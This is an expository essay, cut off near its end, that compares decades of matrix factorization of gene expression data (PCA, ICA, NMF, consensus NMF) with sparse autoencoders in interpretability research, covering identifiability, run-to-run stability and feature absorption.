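# What interpretability can learn from decades of factorizing gene expression data

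## What do the two fields factorize, and how alike are the methods?

Matrix factorization is a family of statistical methods that approximate a large table of numbers as a sum of a few recurring patterns. Since about 2000, biologists have applied these methods to measurements of gene activity, hoping that each pattern corresponds to something cells do, such as dividing or fighting an infection. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, now do something similar with the numbers a network computes while it processes text. Their best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). In both fields, a "factor" is one of the patterns the method returns, and the hard part is deciding whether it means anything.

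### Gene expression as a table

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell can copy into messenger RNA (mRNA), usually as the template for a protein. The amount of mRNA from a gene is the gene's expression. The cells of one body carry nearly the same genes but express them at very different levels, which change with conditions. Microarrays, small chips with probes for thousands of genes, let researchers measure the expression of almost all of an organism's genes at once. The sample might come from a tumour, or from a yeast culture at one moment of an experiment.

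Put the genes in rows and the samples in columns, and the result is an expression matrix $X$. Brunet, Tamayo and colleagues (2004), in *Metagenes and molecular pattern discovery using matrix factorization*, give its usual shape at the time as thousands of genes and fewer than 100 samples. A factorization approximates $X$ by the product of two smaller matrices:

$$X \approx WH, \qquad X_{ij} \approx \sum_{a=1}^{k} W_{ia}H_{aj}$$

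$W$ has a row for every gene and a column for each of the $k$ factors. Each column is a list of gene weights, called a metagene. $H$ has a row for every factor and a column for every sample. Its entries, called usages, measure how strongly each factor is present in each sample. If a metagene has large weights on the genes for copying DNA, a fast-growing tumour should have a high usage of it.

Factorization can describe a dataset with far fewer numbers. One dataset in Brunet and colleagues' paper has 5,000 genes and 38 bone marrow samples from leukemia patients, or 190,000 numbers. Two factors describe it with 10,076. The usual rule for $k$, given in Devarajan's *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2008), is that $W$ and $H$ together should hold fewer numbers than $X$.

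A metagene is only a mathematical construct. Biologists want to find programs, which are sets of genes that cells really switch on together, and they hope that each metagene corresponds to one.

### What each method requires of the factors

Only $X$ is known, so Sompairac, Nazarov and colleagues (2019), in *Independent Component Analysis for Unraveling the Complexity of Cancer Omics Datasets*, call the problem "heavily underdetermined". For any invertible $k \times k$ matrix $R$, the pair $WR$ and $R^{-1}H$ has the same product as $W$ and $H$, so it fits the data equally well. To get an answer, a method has to add some requirement of its own, and the classic methods differ mainly in which one they add.

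Principal component analysis (PCA) requires factors to be orthogonal, meaning at right angles to one another. The first factor captures as much of the variance in the data as one direction can, and each later factor captures as much as possible of what remains. Alter, Brown and Botstein (2000) applied the equivalent matrix operation to yeast in *Singular value decomposition for genome-wide expression data processing and modeling*. Their first dataset followed 5,981 genes through roughly one cycle of cell division, with 14 arrays at 30-minute intervals. The first factor captured more than 90% of the overall expression and hardly changed over time, so they interpreted it as a steady background and removed it. After they also corrected for the scale of the variance, the two leading factors captured about 20% each. Over time, one followed a sine curve and the other a cosine, both with the period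 of the cell cycle.

This result is striking, but it took two factors to describe one biological process. The criterion for matching factors to biology was also loose. Alter and colleagues took a factor to represent a regulatory program "when this pattern is biologically interpretable", and they supported that reading with the known functions of the genes that followed the pattern, so interpretability was both the goal and much of the evidence.

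Independent component analysis (ICA) replaces orthogonality with statistical independence. In the form most common for expression data, a gene's weight in one metagene should carry no information about its weight in another. *Linear modes of gene expression determined by independent component analysis* (Liebermeister, 2002) describes how an algorithm can look for such metagenes. It first "whitens" the data, stretching them until they have the same variance in every direction, which removes linear correlations. Then it rotates the axes until the values along each one are as far as possible from a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Moving away from the normal distribution lowers entropy, because the normal has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variance. Once the data are white, minimizing the entropies of the separate components is equivalent to minimizing the dependence between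 them.

There is also a biological argument for this. A regulator that acts strongly on its target genes and barely on the rest produces weights whose distribution has a tall peak near zero and long tails, which is far from Gaussian. In 77 yeast samples, Liebermeister found factors that tracked phases of the cell cycle and another that tracked the response to a mating pheromone. He suspected that a fifth factor, active in a single sample, was an experimental artefact. Even the good factors included many genes whose functions had no evident connection to the rest.

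Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) allows no negative entries in $W$ or $H$, so contributions can only add up, whereas in PCA and ICA one factor can cancel another. Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung had shown that NMF splits pictures of faces into parts that resemble eyes and noses, and Brunet and colleagues wanted to do the same for tumours. Their algorithm fills $W$ and $H$ with random numbers and updates them repeatedly until the fit stops improving, so different starting values can give different factorizations. With two factors, NMF split the leukemia samples into the two main forms of the disease, myeloid and lymphoblastic, but grouped two lymphoblastic samples with the myeloid ones. A third factor separated the lymphoblastic samples by the type of immune cell involved.

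How much the choice of requirement matters depends on the dataset. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2011), in *Comprehensive evaluation of matrix factorization methods*, used each method to sort the same 38 leukemia samples into two groups. PCA misplaced 16 samples, ICA three and NMF two. On 34 childhood brain tumours, the errors were 16, 14 and 13, so no method did well and their error counts were similar. *Stochastic gradient descent estimation of generalized matrix factorization models* still describes PCA as the most used factorization method in the field. Stephens (2026), in *The menagerie of matrix factorization methods*, observes that analysts often run only one method, although several may give complementary insights.

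The data have changed more than the algebra. Sequencing can now count mRNA molecules in individual cells, so a column of $X$ often represents one cell instead of a blend of many. *Identifying gene expression programs of cell-type identity and cellular activity* treats each cell as a possible mixture of programs for its cell type and programs for its current activity, and separates them with a version of NMF that combines the results of many runs. Buznah, Ishon and Shaham (2026) point out in *PRISM-GEP* that a gene may also belong to more than one program, just as more than one program may be active in a cell.

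The original papers use different terms for the same quantities. Alter and colleagues' "eigengene" is a pattern across samples, so it corresponds to a row of usages, and their "eigenarray" is the metagene. *Enter the Matrix* uses "amplitude matrix" for the gene weights and "pattern matrix" for the usages. Sompairac and colleagues list "loadings", "activations" and "factor strength" as other names for usages. Some papers also transpose the table. *Heritable single-cell gene expression states shape functional variability in innate immune responses* reports a six-factor NMF of 9,166 cells in which the cells are the rows, so $W$ holds the usages and $H$ holds the gene weights.

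### Network activations and the sparse autoencoder

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer computes an activation vector, which is a list of $d$ numbers. Placing these vectors from a large body of text side by side as columns gives a matrix with the same layout as $X$.

Interpretability researchers tried PCA and NMF on such matrices. A key reason these methods lost ground, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), is that they cannot return more directions than the activations have dimensions. Researchers wanted more directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Under the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions.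 In $d$ dimensions, only $d$ directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. The overlaps do little harm if few concepts are active at once.

Superposition remains a hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that neurons can respond to unrelated things even when a network has enough neurons for all its concepts, and that methods like the SAE can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. An interpretable dictionary is therefore poor evidence for superposition.

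The SAE is a small network with two parts. For an activation vector $x$, the encoder computes a much longer vector $z$, most of whose entries should be zero. The decoder then rebuilds $x$ from it:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ex + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of $D$ is one direction in activation space, and the matching entry of $z$ says how strongly that direction is on. A direction together with its activation is a feature. The standard version learns $E$, $b$ and $D$ by minimizing, on average over many token positions,

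$$\lVert x - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the sizes of the entries of $z$, which pushes the SAE toward having few features on. Without a further constraint, the SAE could lower the penalty without turning any features off, by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the columns of $D$ to compensate, so researchers usually fix those columns at length one. The penalty also reduces the activation of features that are clearly present. The TopK variant avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest entries of $z$, commonly between 32 and 150, and setting the rest to zero.

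### How far the parallel goes

Apart from the SAE's encoder, the two models have the same form. The expression model approximates a sample's column of $X$ as $W$ times a column of usages, and the SAE approximates $x$ at one token position as $D$ times $z$.

| Gene expression | Language model |
|---|---|
| Sample or single cell | Token position |
| Gene | Activation dimension |
| Metagene (column of $W$) | Decoder direction (column of $D$) |
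| Usage (entry of $H$) | Feature activation (entry of $z$) |
| Program that the metagene should recover | Concept that the feature should recover |

The requirements overlap too. An SAE with a ReLU follows half of NMF's non-negativity rule, since its feature activations cannot be negative but its directions can have entries of either sign. An SAE is also closer to ICA than it first appears. The usual genomic form of ICA requires the gene weights to be strongly non-Gaussian, with most of them near zero, whereas an SAE makes the usages sparse. But Liebermeister had already suggested applying ICA to the transposed matrix when a dataset has many more samples than genes, which would make the usages independent instead. SAE training data have this shape, with far more token positions than dimensions.

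The table's second row, which matches genes to activation dimensions, is the weakest part of the comparison. A gene has a name and often a known function, and it is the same gene in every laboratory, so biologists can interpret a metagene from its highest-weighted genes. An activation dimension often means nothing by itself. Barez and colleagues explain that no individual axis is special in the main pathway between a transformer's layers, and that one could rotate all the axes without changing the relevant computation. Interpretability researchers therefore usually interpret a feature from the texts that activate it most. So biologists name a factor mainly from $W$, while interpretability researchers mainly use the counterpart of $H$.

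The number of factors differs even more. Expression studies describe thousands of genes with a handful of factors, or a few dozen at most. An SAE has more features than its input has dimensions, four to eight times as many in a typical middle layer, and Sharkey and colleagues cite a dictionary of 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4. If the metagenes are fixed, linearly independent and fewer than the genes, least squares gives a single best set of usages for each sample. But when there are more directions than dimensions, infinitely many vectors $z$ can reconstruct the same $x$ exactly, and the choice among them depends only on the sparsity rule. An SAE's encoder also estimates $z$ in a single step, whereas classical methods search for the best answer for each input.

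Gene expression measurements are noisy, whereas activations are exact because they are the numbers the network computes with. Liebermeister counted large measurement errors among the obstacles to modelling gene regulation in detail, and Alter and colleagues suggested that poor data quality was why one of their results disagreed with an earlier classification of the same genes. A biologist can therefore hope that what a factorization leaves out is mostly noise, but whatever an SAE leaves out is something the network computed. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from the 16-million-feature dictionary, its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with 10% of the computing power. Sharkey and colleagues also report that much of the reconstruction error in SAEs can be predicted linearly from the activation vector, which suggests the error is not random.

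Both models assume that contributions add up, but this is not guaranteed in either field. Biologists commonly work with the logarithm of expression, and adding logarithms means multiplying the original amounts. Sompairac and colleagues still recommend the logarithm for ICA, because without it single genes or single samples often dominate the factors. For neural networks, Barez and colleagues cite good evidence that some concepts behave as directions that add, and counterexamples where the representation is not linear.

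The last big difference is how easily researchers can run experiments. To test a feature, a researcher can add a multiple of its direction to the activations while the model runs and observe the output. A metagene may give weight to thousands of genes, and biologists have no comparable way to turn them all up in proportion in a living cell. Even a partial test means altering cells in the laboratory and measuring them again. Sharkey and colleagues describe the access and control that researchers have over neural networks as "simply not possible in biological systems". If anything, interpretability researchers should find it easier to check what their factors do.

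### Stability, conservation and reproducibility

One can ask whether a factor recurs before asking what it means. In *Determining the optimal number of independent components for reproducible transcriptomic data analysis*, Kairov, Cantini and colleagues (2017) separated recurrence into three properties and measured them with more than 100,000 runs of ICA on 37 cancer datasets.

Stability is whether a factor returns when the same fit is repeated on the same data from another random start. Kairov and colleagues measured this by running ICA many times, clustering matching factors across runs, and scoring how compact each cluster was. Conservation is whether a factor returns when the number of factors is changed on the same data, which they measured by the correlation between matched factors from the two fits. Reproducibility is whether a factor returns in independent data. They measured this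 by keeping the settings fixed and averaging the correlations between matched factors from different datasets. A factor that recurs across several datasets of one cancer type is less likely to be a quirk of one laboratory's measurements. One that recurs across many cancer types may reflect something general, such as cell division or immune cells entering the tumour.

All three carry over to SAEs, which can be retrained from another random seed, with a different dictionary size, or on activations from new text. Comparing SAEs from two separately trained models is harder than comparing two expression datasets, because the models' dimensions do not correspond as genes do. A researcher can still run both models on the same text and compare where their features activate.

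Papers use these terms inconsistently. Brunet and colleagues use "reproducibility" to mean agreement between random starts, and Barez and colleagues use "feature reproducibility" for SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds. Both are stability in Kairov and colleagues' sense. The distinction matters because a method can have one property by construction and still lack another. PCA has no random start, and computing more components doesn't change the earlier ones, so its factors are stable and conserved whatever the data, but whether they are reproducible depends on the data.

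## When do the data determine the factors?

A factorization can reproduce a table exactly and still describe the biology wrongly. Any solution $WH$ can be rewritten as $(WR)(R^{-1}H)$ for any invertible matrix $R$, which gives infinitely many solutions with the same error. Requiring non-negative entries, as NMF does, rules out most of them but often leaves many. A factorization problem is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions allow only one set of factors, up to order and scale. The remaining ambiguity in order and scale is unavoidable but harmless, since doubling a metagene and halving its usages leaves the product unchanged.

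Take three genes measured in two samples:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}7&5\\5&7\\6&6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\\2&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}7&5\\5&7\end{pmatrix}$$

In the first factorization, every gene takes part in both programs, and the first sample uses program 1 twice as strongly as program 2. In the second, gene 1 belongs only to program 1 and gene 2 only to program 2, and the first sample uses the programs in a ratio of 7 to 5. Both factorizations reproduce the table exactly, so we can't tell from the table alone which is right, but an experiment could distinguish them. If a drug shut off program 1 in the first sample, the expression of gene 2 would fall from 5 to 3 according to the first factorization and stay at 5 according to the second.

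There are infinitely many other factorizations. In both samples, gene 3 is the average of genes 1 and 2, so the same must hold in every metagene, and we can choose only how each metagene divides its weight between genes 1 and 2. For program 1, any ratio of gene 1 to gene 2 from 7:5 upward works, including all the weight on gene 1. The same range applies to program 2 with genes 1 and 2 swapped, and we can choose the two ratios independently. The second factorization above is one end of this range. At the other end, the metagenes are the two samples, and each sample uses only one program.

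### The range of equally good answers

Chemists use such methods to work out the pure components of a mixture, and they have calculated these ranges since 1971. Laursen and Hobolth (2021) complain in *A sampling algorithm to compute the set of feasible solutions* that cancer researchers mostly ignore the ranges.

Their formulas for two factors show when the range shrinks to a single point. If a little of metagene 2 is added to metagene 1, the product stays the same only if each sample's usage of program 2 falls in proportion to its usage of program 1. This is impossible if some sample uses program 1 alone, because its usage of program 2 can't fall below zero. Likewise, subtracting a little of metagene 2 from metagene 1 is impossible if some gene belongs to program 2 alone. So the data fix metagene 1 only if they contain both a pure sample of program 1 and a pure gene of program 2. The second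 factorization in the example has pure genes but no pure samples, so its metagenes can still change without changing the product.

Laursen and Hobolth use random sampling to explore the range of solutions that fit equally well, for any number of factors. Their algorithm starts from one NMF solution and mixes each metagene with another chosen at random, keeping every entry non-negative. It adjusts the usages so that the product stays the same, and repeats this until the range of values for each entry stops growing. They ran it on counts of 96 mutation types in 21 breast cancer genomes and 24 lung cancer genomes, where each factor represents a process that causes mutations. Even with five factors, the lung data allowed a wide range of solutions. Some entries barely moved while others varied widely, so the data can closely determine only part of a factor.

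All these solutions have exactly the same error. Noise adds solutions that fit almost as well, and Sawall, Andersons and colleagues adapted the method to noisy data in *Sampling-based computation of the sets of feasible solutions and feasible bands*. The factors of a gene expression matrix may be better determined than those of a table of 96 mutation types, because each extra row or column can only narrow the range of solutions. But whether the range narrows enough depends on the dataset.

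### Assumptions that single out one answer

PCA gets a unique answer by requiring orthogonal factors and ordering them by variance. Applied directly to the example, it returns one factor with equal weight on all three genes and a second that gives genes 1 and 2 opposite signs. These factors resemble neither of the two stories above. Orthogonality is hard to defend biologically, because two programs that raise many of the same genes are not orthogonal. Ordering by variance also fails to determine the factors when two of them capture equal variance, since any rotation of the pair then does equally well. Alter and colleagues' two cell-cycle factors, a sine and a cosine, each captured about 20% of the variance, so PCA could hardly distinguish them from the same two waves shifted in time.

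ICA can find a unique answer if at most one of the independent sources is Gaussian. After whitening, the method still has to find the right rotation. Two independent Gaussian sources of equal variance form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so no rotation of them fits the data better than another. If only one source is Gaussian, ICA can identify the others by their shape, and the Gaussian one is what remains. In the usual genomic form of ICA, independence means that programs share only about as many genes as chance would produce, but two programs with a common regulator would probably share more.

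An important condition for NMF is separability, which goes back to a 2003 paper by David Donoho and Victoria Stodden. It means that each factor appears somewhere on its own. Barez and colleagues describe it in terms of samples, with at least one nearly pure example of every factor. *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (Moran, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) describes it in terms of measured variables, with an "anchor feature" for every factor. For expression data, this is a gene that depends on that factor and no other.

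In the worked example, requiring an anchor gene for each program selects the second factorization, while requiring a pure sample for each selects the one whose metagenes are the samples themselves. Both assumptions give a unique result, so a unique result isn't evidence that the assumption was right. Anchor genes seem more plausible than pure samples for tumour samples, which blend many kinds of cell. Single cells come closer to being pure, but a dividing cell runs the program for its cell type as well as the one for division.

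Moran and colleagues extend the anchor idea to models in which a neural network, instead of a matrix, turns factors into measurements. Their sparse variational autoencoder (sparse VAE) lets each gene depend on only a few factors. They prove that the factors are identifiable if each has at least two anchor genes that respond to it in the same way. Such a pair covaries more strongly than an anchor and a non-anchor do, so one can find the anchors from the data. Factors may be correlated, but each must vary more than it covaries with any other, which excludes two factors that always rise and fall together. Even then, the model recovers each factor only up to a possibly nonlinear change of scale.

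In a simulation with 1,000 samples, seven variables and two correlated factors, the sparse VAE recovered both factors and switched off its three extra ones. An ordinary VAE recovered only one. However, the simulated data had anchors built in, and it is a strong assumption that a real cell has two genes with the same response to a program.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that unsupervised learning cannot recover the hidden factors of a general nonlinear model without additional structure. Moran and colleagues explain that this is because a different set of factors can have the same likelihood as the true ones, so even infinite data would not distinguish them. In *Position* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues apply this result to interpretability. The usual evidence for an SAE shows that it has found a sparse description of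 the activations, but not that this description is the only one, even when people can interpret its features.

A more modest goal is to separate groups of factors. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is often possible under weaker assumptions. If one gene depends on factors 1 and 2 and another depends on factors 2 and 3, factor 2 can be separated from factors 1 and 3, even when the relationship is nonlinear. But the proof assumes that the map from factors to data is smooth and loses no information. This is impossible when there are more factors than measured variables, which is the case that matters most for SAEs.

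### Dictionaries with more directions than dimensions

Anchor genes have no obvious counterpart in a language model, since there is no reason to expect an arbitrary activation axis to depend on a single concept. For an SAE, uniqueness therefore has to come from the feature activations, in particular from the assumption that only a few features are active at once.

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves that sparsity can be enough to determine the factors. It assumes that every data vector is exactly $y = Aa$, where the dictionary $A$ has $m$ columns and at most $k$ entries of $a$ are nonzero. The first condition, called the spark condition, is that two different vectors $a$ with at most $k$ nonzero entries never produce the same $y$. Equivalently, any $2k$ columns of $A$ are linearly independent.

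Four ribs of an umbrella show how the condition can fail. Each pair of opposite ribs adds up to the same vector along the handle. If the ribs are dictionary directions, that vector has two equally sparse descriptions with no direction in common, and the data can't determine which pair was active. Randomly chosen directions almost never have this relationship, provided the space has enough dimensions for the number of active features.

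The second condition is that the data contain enough examples of every possible set of $k$ active features. Any other dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data with at most $k$ active features must then equal $A$, up to order and scale. To see the idea of the proof, suppose two features are active at a time. Examples with features 1 and 2 fill one plane, and examples with features 1 and 3 fill another. The planes cross in a line, which is the direction of feature 1. If feature 1 only ever appeared with feature 2, the data would determine their shared plane but not the directions inside it, and the rotation problem would return.

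Hillar and Sommer's proof uses $k+1$ randomly drawn examples for every possible set of $k$ features. By that count, a dictionary of 4,096 features with 40 active, a modest size for an SAE, would need about $10^{98}$ examples, while training runs use millions or billions of token positions. That many examples are sufficient but may be far more than necessary, and Hillar and Sommer point to experiments in which much less data was enough. Still, the theorem offers no guarantee for an SAE of realistic size. It also assumes perfect reconstruction and doesn't show that any training procedure will find the unique solution.

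### Do sparse autoencoders meet the conditions?

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 have tried to bring this theory closer to practice. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the smallest set of features that explains the data is identifiable, so we don't need to know the number of features beforehand. The proof still requires a limit on how many features are on in one example, and at least as many examples as features.

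*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features uniquely minimize the SAE's own loss in the limit of extreme sparsity, when almost every input contains at most one active concept. When several concepts are active at once, features can shrink or vanish. TopK SAEs usually keep dozens of features active at each token, so this guarantee covers a case far from actual use.

Another condition in classical theory is low coherence, meaning that the dictionary directions are close to perpendicular. Barez and colleagues think high coherence is probably unavoidable in language models, because the models' concepts are correlated. One workaround they describe is to fine-tune the language model together with the SAE while forcing the directions to be perpendicular. This makes the features easier to identify, but they are then features of the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

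*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proposes a condition that one can measure on an ordinary SAE. The classical condition requires every combination of $k$ directions to be nearly perpendicular, and there are far too many combinations to check. The paper's condition covers only combinations that occur in the data. It requires the directions of all features active on either of two inputs to be nearly perpendicular to one another. If two SAEs meet this condition, reconstruct their inputs well and have varied enough sets of active features, they must have nearly the same dictionary and activations.

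They also prove that for some dictionaries, any encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs the inputs equally well but turns on different features. Agreement on the dictionary therefore does not guarantee agreement on which features are active. The umbrella is the simplest illustration. The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist, so experiments are needed to find out whether a trained SAE has one.

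Nelson and colleagues therefore modified the TopK SAE. They allowed negative activations, penalised overlap between directions that tend to be active together, and gave the encoder five steps instead of one. Then they trained pairs of SAEs and scored how closely their active features matched, from 0 for no shared features to 1 for identical sets. On artificial data made from 4,096 known directions in 768 dimensions, the score rose from 0.11 for the standard SAE to 0.997 with all three changes. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the same changes lowered the score from 0.40 to 0.375. Allowing negative activations without the other two changes gave the highest score there, 0.63.

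The paper attributes the disappointing result on real activations to difficulties in training, since the five-step encoder also had the lowest reconstruction error. That may be right, but the result could also come from a difference in the data. The artificial data were built as sparse sums of fixed directions, and nobody knows how closely a language model's activations follow that pattern.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when a network would learn activations of that form. They study a classifier whose correct answers depend on $n'$ independent combinations of hidden variables, where $n'$ may be smaller than the number of variables. If the layer has at least $n'$ dimensions, the best possible network represents those combinations linearly. Sparse dictionary learning can then recover the individual variables, provided they are sparse enough and the combinations satisfy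 the spark condition. With fewer than $n'$ dimensions, the best representation is generally nonlinear, so the SAE's linear model of the activations is wrong. In simulations with $n'=8$, nonlinear encoders did better than linear ones below eight dimensions, and the gap closed at eight. So superposition alone does not prevent recovery, but too much compression does. There is no obvious way to count $n'$ for a real language model.

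Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, blame the SAE's objective, which depends only on one layer's activations and not on what the next layer does with them. They argue that a dictionary must also be closed under the network's computation, meaning that carrying a feature forward one layer gives something the same dictionary can express. With this added condition, they describe the step from one layer to the next by a matrix and prove that its eigenvalues can be estimated from a finite sample, with no ambiguity except their order.

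This goes too far as a diagnosis of SAEs. Hillar and Sommer's theorem obtains a unique dictionary without reference to a next layer, so closure cannot be necessary for uniqueness in general. Dhor and Chen's experiment with the identifiable directions, the ones that go with their eigenvalues, is more useful. On a task in which a model has to work out who receives something in a sentence, these directions predicted the effects of ablations better than random ones but worse than principal components. "The identifiable object and the legible object are not the same object," they conclude. Hillar and Sommer had similarly found that a dictionary learned from compressed patches of photographs looked like random noise. Its activations still matched those of the familiar dictionary learned from the full patches, so readability is a poor test of whether a method has found the right factors.

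### Feature absorption

Sometimes the true dictionary does not even have the lowest loss. Suppose that concept B occurs only with concept A, in 10% of A's cases. The true dictionary has one direction for each concept, so it uses an average of 1.1 active features per case of A. If the direction for B is replaced with the sum of the two directions, only the first feature is active when A occurs without B, only the second is active when they occur together, and the average falls to 1.0. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so a loss that penalizes active features is lower for the second dictionary.

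The L1 penalty leads to the same choice. If the two directions are perpendicular and each concept has strength one, the penalty for a case with both concepts is 2 with the true dictionary and $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, with the merged one. The average penalty per case of A falls from 1.1 to 1.04. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so the wrong dictionary has the lower loss however small the penalty's weight is.

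David Chanin and colleagues named this effect feature absorption in 2024. In a typical example, an SAE has a feature for words that start with S, but it stays off for "short". A separate feature for "short" activates instead, and its direction has absorbed part of the "starts with S" direction. Anyone using the general feature as a detector would miss those cases, and reading the texts that activate it most would not reveal the gap. Barez and colleagues describe a check that uses a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of the concept. If the probe's output is high where the SAE feature is off, and another active feature points partly in the probe's direction, absorption is the likely cause.

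Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that the problem is general. He derives a condition that every optimal solution of the L1 objective must satisfy. A feature that turns on only when another is active always violates this condition, unless the two directions are identical. A dictionary with both a "dog" and a "labrador" feature is therefore not optimal at any nonzero angle between them. An optimal dictionary instead has separate features for labradors and for other dogs, or for each breed. So the absence of a hierarchy in an SAE is not evidence that the network lacks one.

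Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. He found no violations among the 14 million ordered pairs formed by about 3,700 sufficiently active features. Violations appeared when he ran the same SAE on French and German Wikipedia or on computer code. For example, a feature for French loan words was active so often in French text that it was on whenever a certain grammatical feature was. The derivation assumes an ideal encoder, and passing the test does not prove that a dictionary is optimal. But this contrast is what one would expect if training had eliminated violations on the kind of data the SAE was trained on.

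Absorption also shows why the uniqueness theorems do not apply to nested concepts, such as "labrador" and "dog". Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires examples of every combination of features, including a labrador that is not a dog. Nelson and colleagues assume less, but they also exclude any feature that never appears without a particular other one. Such pairs are common in language.

Gene expression has them too, for example when only one type of cell runs a certain activity program. Standard NMF doesn't penalize the number of programs in use, so it doesn't favor the merged version. But no sample contains the activity program by itself, so its metagene can include some of the cell-type program without changing the fit. A biologist could then mistake ordinary markers of the cell type for part of the activity program. An experiment that turned on the activity program in a different type of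 cell could correct this mistake, but better fitting would not.

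## Do the same factors come back when the fit is repeated?

NMF, ICA and SAE training all start from random numbers, so two runs on the same data can produce different factors. This can happen because the data allow several equally good answers, as in the three-gene example, or because a run stopped at a local optimum, a solution that no small change can improve even though a better one exists elsewhere. Neither problem is visible in the output of a single run. Biologists learned to repeat the fit many times and keep the factors that recur, and interpretability researchers have recently started to do the same with SAEs.

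### Comparing runs by how they group the samples

Brunet and colleagues found a way to compare NMF runs without matching up their metagenes. After each run, they grouped the samples by the metagene each one used most. They recorded the result in a square table, with a 1 for each pair of samples in the same group and a 0 for every other pair. The average of these tables over many runs is the consensus matrix. Each entry is the fraction of runs in which two samples were grouped together, so a perfectly stable grouping gives only zeros and ones. Brunet and colleagues found that 20 to 100 runs were enough, and Devarajan gives a range of 50 to 200.

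To summarize the consensus matrix in one number, they built a tree that starts by joining the samples that most often group together. Each pair of samples then has two distances: one minus its entry in the matrix, and the height at which the tree joins the pair. The cophenetic correlation is the correlation between these two sets of distances, and it equals 1 if the grouping is perfectly stable.

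Suppose NMF sorts samples A, B and C into two groups, and A joins B in 80% of runs and C in 20%. The distances from the consensus matrix are 0.2 for A and B, 0.8 for A and C, and 1 for B and C. The tree joins A and B at 0.2, then adds C at 0.9, the average of its distances to the other two. The cophenetic correlation is 0.97, even though A joins C in a fifth of runs. With a 60:40 split it would be 0.76. The correlation can therefore be only slightly below 1 when the groupings are quite unstable, so the matrix itself is worth checking.

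A single run can miss that other runs would group the same samples differently. Brunet and colleagues also sorted the leukemia samples into two groups with a self-organizing map, an older clustering method. In about 70% of runs, the map separated the myeloid leukemias from the lymphoblastic ones. In the rest, it grouped the T-cell lymphoblastic leukemias with the myeloid samples. NMF separated the two types with every random start.

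However, a stable grouping of samples doesn't guarantee stable metagenes. A sample's group depends only on which of its usages is largest, so gene weights can change between runs without affecting the consensus matrix. Frigyesi and Höglund (2008), in *Non-Negative Matrix Factorization for the Analysis of Complex Gene Expression Data*, also object that the number of factors need not equal the number of groups. Two overlapping metagenes can produce four kinds of sample, which use neither metagene, only the first, only the second, or both, but Brunet's rule would still sort them into two groups.

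### Comparing the factors themselves

Himberg and Hyvärinen (2003) had already developed Icasso, a method that works on the factors directly. It runs ICA many times, pools all the components, and clusters them by the absolute value of their pairwise correlations. It uses the absolute value because the sign of an ICA component is arbitrary. Nearly every run should produce a close copy of a reliable component, and these copies should form a tight cluster. Icasso scores each cluster by the average similarity among its members minus their average similarity to all components outside it, so an ideal cluster scores 1.

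The user can vary the random start, the data, or both. Varying only the start tests the algorithm, while varying the data by resampling it with replacement (bootstrapping) tests whether there are enough data to determine the component. Himberg and Hyvärinen let the user choose the number of clusters, whereas the newer software package stabilized-ica sets it to the number of components in each run, according to its documentation page *Icasso algorithm*. The stability measure that Kairov and colleagues applied to cancer data follows the same procedure.

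Himberg and Hyvärinen tested Icasso on two minutes of recordings of the magnetic fields around a person's head. They ran ICA 15 times with 20 components, which gave 300 estimates to cluster. The two most reliable components came from eye movements, the third from the heartbeat, the fifth and sixth from biting muscles, and the seventh from a digital watch. The fourth was unidentified. Icasso worked as intended, since these are all real signals in the recording. But most of them didn't come from the brain, and the reliability ranking doesn't distinguish neural processes from other sources, such as the watch.

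### Consensus NMF

In *Identifying gene expression programs of cell-type identity and cellular activity*, Kotliar and colleagues (2019) brought the same idea to single-cell data. On simulated cells, they noticed that single runs of NMF often stopped at local optima where one program was split between two factors, or two programs shared one. Their method, consensus NMF, works as follows:

1. Run NMF many times with the same number of factors and different random starts. They used 200 runs in the simulations.
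2. Scale every metagene to length one and put them all in one pool.
3. Measure each metagene's average distance to its nearest neighbours in the pool, and drop it if this distance is too large. The number of neighbours is 30% of the number of runs, so a metagene survives only if something similar turned up in roughly 30% of runs.
4. Cluster the remaining metagenes into as many clusters as there are factors, and take the median weight of each gene in each cluster.
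5. Keep these consensus metagenes fixed and recalculate the usages of every cell by least squares, without allowing negative values.

The last step is necessary because the medians combine metagenes from different runs, and the usages from any one run no longer fit them.

Kotliar and colleagues simulated 15,000 cells of 13 types. Some cells of four types also ran an activity program, which contributed between 10% and 70% of their expression. Another 6% of the "cells" were doublets, pairs of cells measured as one. The team generated 20 replicates at each of three noise levels.

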